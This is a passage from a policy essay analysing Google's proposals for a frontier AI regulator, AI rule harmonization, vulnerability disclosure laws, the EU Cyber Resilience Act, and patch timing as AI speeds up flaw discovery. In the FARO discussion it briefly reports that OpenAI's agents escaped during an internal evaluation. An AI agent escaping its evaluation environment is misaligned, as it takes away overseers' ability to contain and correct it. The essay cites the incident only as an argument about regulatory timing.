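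Each member would publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for, what it will do at each level of risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. Outside auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would formally declare to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would examine the models themselves only once the FARO had agreed on technical standards. They would report confidentially to the FARO, after giving the company a chance to correct problems. The government would separately continue to get early access to the most capable models for national security testing.

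At first, the audits would check whether companies follow their own frameworks more than they would check the models themselves. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The plan's benefit depends heavily on how soon the technical standards are ready, and Google sets no date for them.

The idea soon won support from people who often disagree. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar plan, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called thoughtful, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed tech regulation, preferred the plan to direct government control. By September the Trump administration was reportedly considering such a body.

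Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed several objections to the plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in July. Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law program at the University of Texas, asked whether the plan was too weak after the Hugging Face attack and whether something like a kill switch was needed. Walker replied that the FARO would add to classified government testing, not replace it, and that lighter regulation would keep American models ahead. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, and a declaration before public release would have come too late. But Google also wants standards for building and testing models, which would matter more in such a case.

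Frazier also raised the suspicion that large companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out, and the opposite worry that the body would become another slow government agency. Walker said that its designers should learn from the boards and incentives of earlier bodies, and that people doing the most advanced work are best placed to keep standards up to date. His reply addresses the worry about slowness better than the suspicion about rivals. When Frazier asked whether the rules would push every developer toward the big laboratories' current methods, Walker answered that they should regulate results, not the science.

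Gondwe objects that the companies would pay for the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He is also troubled by Google's wish to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", because a regulator must be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete. He would require a public-interest majority on the board, funding guaranteed by law, public summaries of audits and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. None of these changes would remove the speed and expertise that Walker values, so Google has little reason to refuse them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a similar division of work in which a federal agency makes the final decision on anything that could stop a company from releasing a model.

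Snyder's objection to unbalanced rules also applies to the FARO. The FARO would bind American laboratories that obey the law, while attackers could turn to open-weight models from countries outside the system. For this reason, Rescorla considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. Google supports the FARO anyway, presumably because the best closed models are still the most dangerous and their developers can be held responsible for them. That is a good reason, but it implies that a rule can be worth having even if attackers will ignore it.

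### Making the rules compatible

Harmonization means making the rules of different jurisdictions compatible, so that one set of practices satisfies them all. Snyder doesn't use the word in his essay, and Google more often writes about alignment or interoperability. Compatible rules would save companies money, but Google also wants them for security, so that AI defenses can learn from attacks in many countries and operate across borders. For example, a model can use data from an attack on a hospital in Germany to help a hospital in Ohio only if the law allows the data to be transferred between countries.

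The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, as Google recommends, but it also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, but Walker warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. He was particularly worried about slower approvals, departures from EU copyright law and demands that might expose trade secrets.

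Europe has since delayed parts of the Act. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", in the National Law Review (July 2026), reported that the duties for high-risk systems will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. According to Digital Watch's *Aligning AI Governance Across the Tech Stack ITI C-Suite Panel*, David Zapolsky of Amazon blamed such delays, in Europe and Colorado, on regulating before understanding the technology. Corporate lobbying against the rules may also have contributed, so a postponement is weak evidence that a law was unwise.

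American states have moved ahead of Congress on AI. In 2024 Walker counted more than 600 state bills on the subject. California gives large developers 15 days to report serious safety incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). A company can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, so this difference is mostly a nuisance. Differing definitions are a bigger problem. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Google suggests ten times that figure as a first test for the FARO, so a model between the two figures could face the EU's strictest duties and none from the FARO.

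Google has supported some state laws on frontier AI but wants the federal government to lead. It also hopes that other countries will automatically accept models that the FARO has verified. Frazier asked whether anyone abroad would trust a system so rooted in the United States. Walker answered that American and international work could proceed in parallel, and that the FARO would draw on international standards organizations. Gondwe replies in effect that some countries would write the standards and others would adopt them. A regulator in Washington might not test how a model performs in Swahili or Quechua, and a government that accepted its verification would still need to check that itself.

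The international AI summits have produced promises instead of law. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The Seoul promise has probably done more for harmonization than any declaration, because the EU code, California's law and Google's FARO plan all build on the same kind of published framework. A company can write one framework and adapt it for each regulator. Governments should be more careful about copying untested rules. If the EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities has a flaw, for example, copying it would put users everywhere at risk.

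## Disclosing vulnerabilities and sharing information with governments

The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities is the sort of law that worried Snyder in April 2023. In a post that month, he noted that governments had begun, for the first time, to pass or propose laws requiring companies to tell them privately about vulnerabilities. He didn't reject such laws, but he wanted them to follow established practice for handling vulnerabilities and not to undermine users' security.

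### What Snyder proposed in April 2023

Snyder made four proposals in the post, and the unsigned white paper *Escaping the Doom Loop* details them. He wanted software companies and governments to publish more about which vulnerabilities attackers exploit and how many users install the fixes. According to Google, some companies release a fix without mentioning that attackers already use the flaw. A hospital that knew about the attacks could install that patch before other patches and check whether anyone had broken in. Snyder announced that Google would commit to disclosing any evidence that attackers had exploited its products. SC Media reported that Google was already doing so within seven days of discovery, so the commitment mostly formalized an existing practice.

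Snyder also wanted more attention to the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. Google sympathizes with organizations that patch late, because critics often scold them without considering how hard patching is. It wants companies to publish how much testing each patch needs and how often patches fail. It also asks whether companies offer security fixes separately from new features. A hospital, for example, can test a small fix faster than a whole new version of its records system.

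The proposal to remove root causes is the one best supported by data. Snyder's figure of more than a third comes from Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, which found that 17 of the 40 exploited zero-days it analyzed from 2022, or 42.5 percent, were variants of known bugs. Google blames vendors that don't understand the underlying mistake or don't prioritize fixing it. It adds that a developer could follow all of the US government's secure development guidelines without considering a memory-safe language, which would prevent a common class of errors. But Google asks for partnerships between government and industry rather than a legal duty, so a careless vendor could ignore the advice.

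Snyder also proposed legal protection for good-faith researchers. Google argues that the law should consider a researcher's intent, and it opposes barring people with criminal records from disclosure programs.

### How an early report could leak

Suppose attackers use the search-box flaw to copy one hospital's patient files. The software company finds out on Monday and needs ten days to write and test a patch. Apart from the attackers, only a few of the company's engineers know about the flaw. The law requires the company to tell a government agency by Tuesday, and the agency passes the report to its counterparts in 20 other countries where hospitals use the program. If five people at each of those agencies read the report, a hundred more people know about the flaw a week before any hospital can fix it.

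The report could leak even if everyone who receives it is honest. Someone might forward it to the wrong colleague, or a spy might already be reading one agency's email. Even if the report contained no exploit, a skilled attacker who learned from it that the search box was faulty could work out the rest. An intelligence service might also ask its country's cyber agency for the report and use the flaw itself.

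*Balancing risk*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry alliance, makes the same argument and adds that no government agency is in a position to help write the patch. Google also objects to laws that require researchers to tell a government about a vulnerability before they tell the vendor. Its white paper links to China's disclosure rules and to the EU act, then a proposal.

### Stockpiled zero-days and spyware

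Snyder had described leaks of this kind to the European Parliament in June 2022. According to the unofficial transcript in *Microsoft, Google und Facebook kritisieren Staatstrojaner*, he said that vendors who secretly stockpile zero-days endanger the whole internet if someone breaks into their systems. Several spyware vendors had suffered such break-ins over the previous ten years. He was talking about private companies, not governments. When in 't Veld asked for more about stockpiling, Snyder answered, but his answer is missing from the transcript. Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft then said she wanted to echo it and called the practice incredibly concerning.

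Ciglic recommended that governments adopt something like the US vulnerabilities equities process, in which officials weigh the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret against the danger to the software's users. Google praised the same process in its white paper ten months later, but wanted governments to publish how many flaws they disclose and how many they withhold.

The comparison with spyware supports only part of the worry about reporting laws. A spyware vendor wants its flaws to stay unpatched for years, while a company that reports a flaw under the EU act is normally already working on a fix. A stolen government list of reported flaws would therefore lose its value much sooner than a spyware vendor's list. Attackers could still use it to do a lot of damage in the ten days before the hospital's patch arrives.

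Snyder told the committee that Google was tracking more than 30 vendors of exploits and surveillance tools. Commercial vendors had developed seven of the nine zero-days that one Google team discovered in 2021. He asked governments to consider extending the American sanctions on two Israeli firms, NSO Group and Candiru, to other firms, and to make vendors more open and require them to know their customers. In July 2024, Snyder and Chun defended the court filing in *Dada v. NSO Group* in which Google and other companies argued that existing American anti-hacking law should cover people hacked abroad on American platforms such as Android or iOS.

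### The governments' case for early reporting

Attackers who are already using a flaw know about it, but their next victims may not if it is kept secret. In the hospital example, the agency could tell every hospital on Tuesday to take the records system off the internet until the patch was ready, without explaining exactly why. It might also notice that two other companies had reported attacks by the same group. A legal duty to report break-ins can overcome a software company's commercial reasons for keeping quiet about them.

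Snyder's account of Google's practice supports part of this case. He told the Parliament that Google works most closely with the government teams responsible for defense, and contacts a country directly when it detects a threat there. So he accepts that governments can use such information. He objects to compulsory reports that come too early or reach too many people. His argument about the number of recipients is a good one, because it is useful to tell one agency that can warn hospitals, but a twentieth agency adds less protection than the first and about as much risk.

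### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its technical requirements will apply from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has to send:

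- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available

Severe security incidents require the same first two steps, with a final report a month after the second. The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs and that was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to the national incident response team where the company has its main establishment, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. ENISA normally sees it at the same time, and the national team passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is available. Those teams also share some information with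 the authorities that enforce product rules, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The duty covers only vulnerabilities that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. If a researcher finds the search-box flaw before any attacker does, the company doesn't have to report it and can prepare a patch in private. This limit removes much of the danger Snyder described, but the duty still covers the hospital example, in which attackers found the flaw first.

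In October 2023, 56 experts, including Google's Vint Cerf, had asked for much more in an open letter, which R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces. They feared that dozens of agencies would hold a live database of unpatched flaws, and that researchers would stop reporting flaws if each report led to many government notifications. They wanted the EU to drop the reporting duty or rewrite it to require reports only after a fix was public, ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attack, and exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research.

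The 24-hour deadline remained, but the reference to a malicious actor gives researchers roughly the exemption they wanted. Reports do not have to wait for a patch, but the first national team notified can delay sharing a report with its counterparts in exceptional circumstances. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these delays in December 2025. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act*, a draft allowed delay if a fix would be ready within 72 hours, if the report contained enough information to build an exploit, or if a security incident had hit the receiving team. Two industry groups, including the Hacking Policy Council, pointed out in their comments that most EU countries have no law or formal policy on how their governments may keep or use vulnerability reports.

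That gap is probably the act's most serious weakness. A ban on passing reports to intelligence services would still let the agencies that warn hospitals receive them, and the EU could add it without changing any deadline. It would also set a better example abroad. Eleven civil society groups warned in June 2023 that other countries might copy the reporting duty, as Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts urge EU to rethink vulnerability disclosure plans* noted. A government with weaker courts might copy the duty without the limits.

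### The Hacking Policy Council and the legal defense fund

Apart from Google itself, Snyder's main channel for influencing such laws is the Hacking Policy Council. Google founded it in April 2023 with the chip maker Intel, the security firm Luta Security and the bug bounty companies HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti. Snyder told SC Media that the founders were "very much a coalition of the willing" and had no real criteria for membership. Several founders earn money when organizations invite outside hackers to test their systems, so the council has a commercial interest in favorable disclosure laws, but it also has practical knowledge that few legislators have.

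The Hacking Policy Council mostly comments on draft rules. It lists submissions up to October 2026 and still names Snyder on its advisory committee. In the United States, it wrote to the Treasury's sanctions office in May 2023, asking it to confirm that companies may receive flaw reports from people in sanctioned countries, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of such statements. It has since commented on incident reporting for critical infrastructure and, in October 2026, on modernizing the national vulnerability database for AI. It sent the EU recommendations on the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2023, before the council's own launch, and was still commenting on guidance for the act in April 2026. The list doesn't show who drafted each submission. The 24-hour rule suggests that the council has limited influence in Brussels.

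Google also provided the first money for the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit that helps good-faith researchers pay for lawyers. Its founders had in mind cases like that of Josh Renaud, a newspaper reporter. Missouri's governor pursued him for months after he found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers, according to The Record's *Cybersecurity firms to launch legal support fund, advocacy group for ethical hackers*. In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three students who had found flaws in its payment system.

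Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith research under the main federal hacking law. That policy wouldn't have stopped either case, because the threats came from a state governor and a local agency. Researchers also still face action from companies and foreign governments, according to Dark Reading's *New Policy Group Wants to Improve Cybersecurity Disclosure, Support Researchers* (2023). The fund can help a researcher who has already received a threatening letter. Changing state laws would protect far more people, including those who never report a flaw for fear of receiving one. The council has asked states to change their charging policies.

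### More flaws than anyone can patch

When Snyder wrote in 2023, finding a serious vulnerability usually took an expert a lot of time. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel on 12 June 2026, Ari Schwartz described how this had changed. A company had told Schwartz that two years earlier it had to rush out about 50 big patches across all its software, and that Anthropic's Mythos was now finding 40 flaws a day that needed such patches. Schwartz called that a 300-fold increase, which is about right if the 50 patches covered a whole year. About 15 percent of the flaws Mythos finds are reportedly chains of minor flaws that are critical when combined. These figures are second-hand and Schwartz didn't name the company, but Project Zero describes the same trend in its own work.

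Schwartz also described a critical infrastructure operator that usually got two or three patches in each download from a security supplier but now got 50. The operator said it could handle only three, because it had to test each one against all its other systems. The supplier replied that every other piece of software would soon have 50 patches a week too. At that rate, the operator would fall behind by 47 patches a week for each program it runs.

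On 2 June, ten days before the panel, President Trump signed an executive order that creates a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America read out its tasks. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators will voluntarily work with the government to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. Trivedi hoped most of the effort would go into fixing flaws, which is the harder problem. Speaking for Google, Kate Charlet welcomed the order and saw a need for such a body for flaws that don't suit the usual disclosure process.

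The clearinghouse could become the kind of target that the 2023 letter warned about, with thousands of unpatched flaws in one place. But joining is voluntary, and members benefit if it tells them which patches matter most, so it fits Snyder's position better than compulsory reporting does. Companies also need to know that sharing won't get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, but Congress has recently renewed it for only months at a time. Schwartz called a long renewal the most important thing Congress could do, and the Hacking Policy Council had written in support of renewal in July 2025.

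### Shorter deadlines and slow patching

Project Zero tells a vendor about a flaw and publishes the details after a fixed time, to give the vendor a reason to hurry. This has worked at least sometimes. Project Zero (2019) found that one vendor responded 40 percent faster to reports on the same product over seven years. From 2021, vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and if they met that deadline, users got another 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would also name the vendor and product within about a week of its report.

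On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced the extra 30 days with a single countdown (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, with few exceptions. Silvanovich gives three reasons. AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, it lets them work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, and Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Project Zero phased the change in because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users, and that they might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones.

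Google objected in 2023 to showing unpatched flaws to governments, yet its researchers will soon publish unpatched flaws to everyone after 30 days. The difference is that the vendor first gets a month to fix the problem. But for flaws under active attack, Project Zero has allowed only seven days, which is much closer to the EU's approach. Silvanovich's reasoning also weakens Snyder's 2023 objection, because keeping a flaw secret protects users less if attackers will soon find it anyway. The naming policy fits badly with the open letter's claim that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. AI probably makes that claim truer, since a model can search a named product much faster than a person can.

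The new deadlines could help or hurt a hospital that can't patch quickly. If the records company would otherwise have taken 80 days to fix the search box, a 30-day limit might bring the patch seven weeks sooner. But the hospital may have less time to install it before the details are public. Under the old policy, a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113, as Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explains. Under the current policy, publication comes on day 90, a week after the patch. From 2028, if a vendor takes 25 days to release a patch, its customers would have five days to install it before publication.

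Silvanovich would answer that those extra weeks gave a false sense of security, since attackers can learn what they need from the patch itself. That is largely true of capable attackers, but less capable ones may still wait for a published explanation, and they are a threat to small hospitals too. Shorter deadlines will probably help customers whose software updates automatically and, at least at first, leave those who have to test every patch by hand somewhat worse off.

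Such a hospital would gain more from the less noticed half of Snyder's 2023 post, which is about making patches easier to install. The records company could send the search-box fix separately from its new features, or switch the search box off remotely until the hospital had tested the fix. The new clearinghouse could tell the hospital which three of that week's 50 patches to install first.
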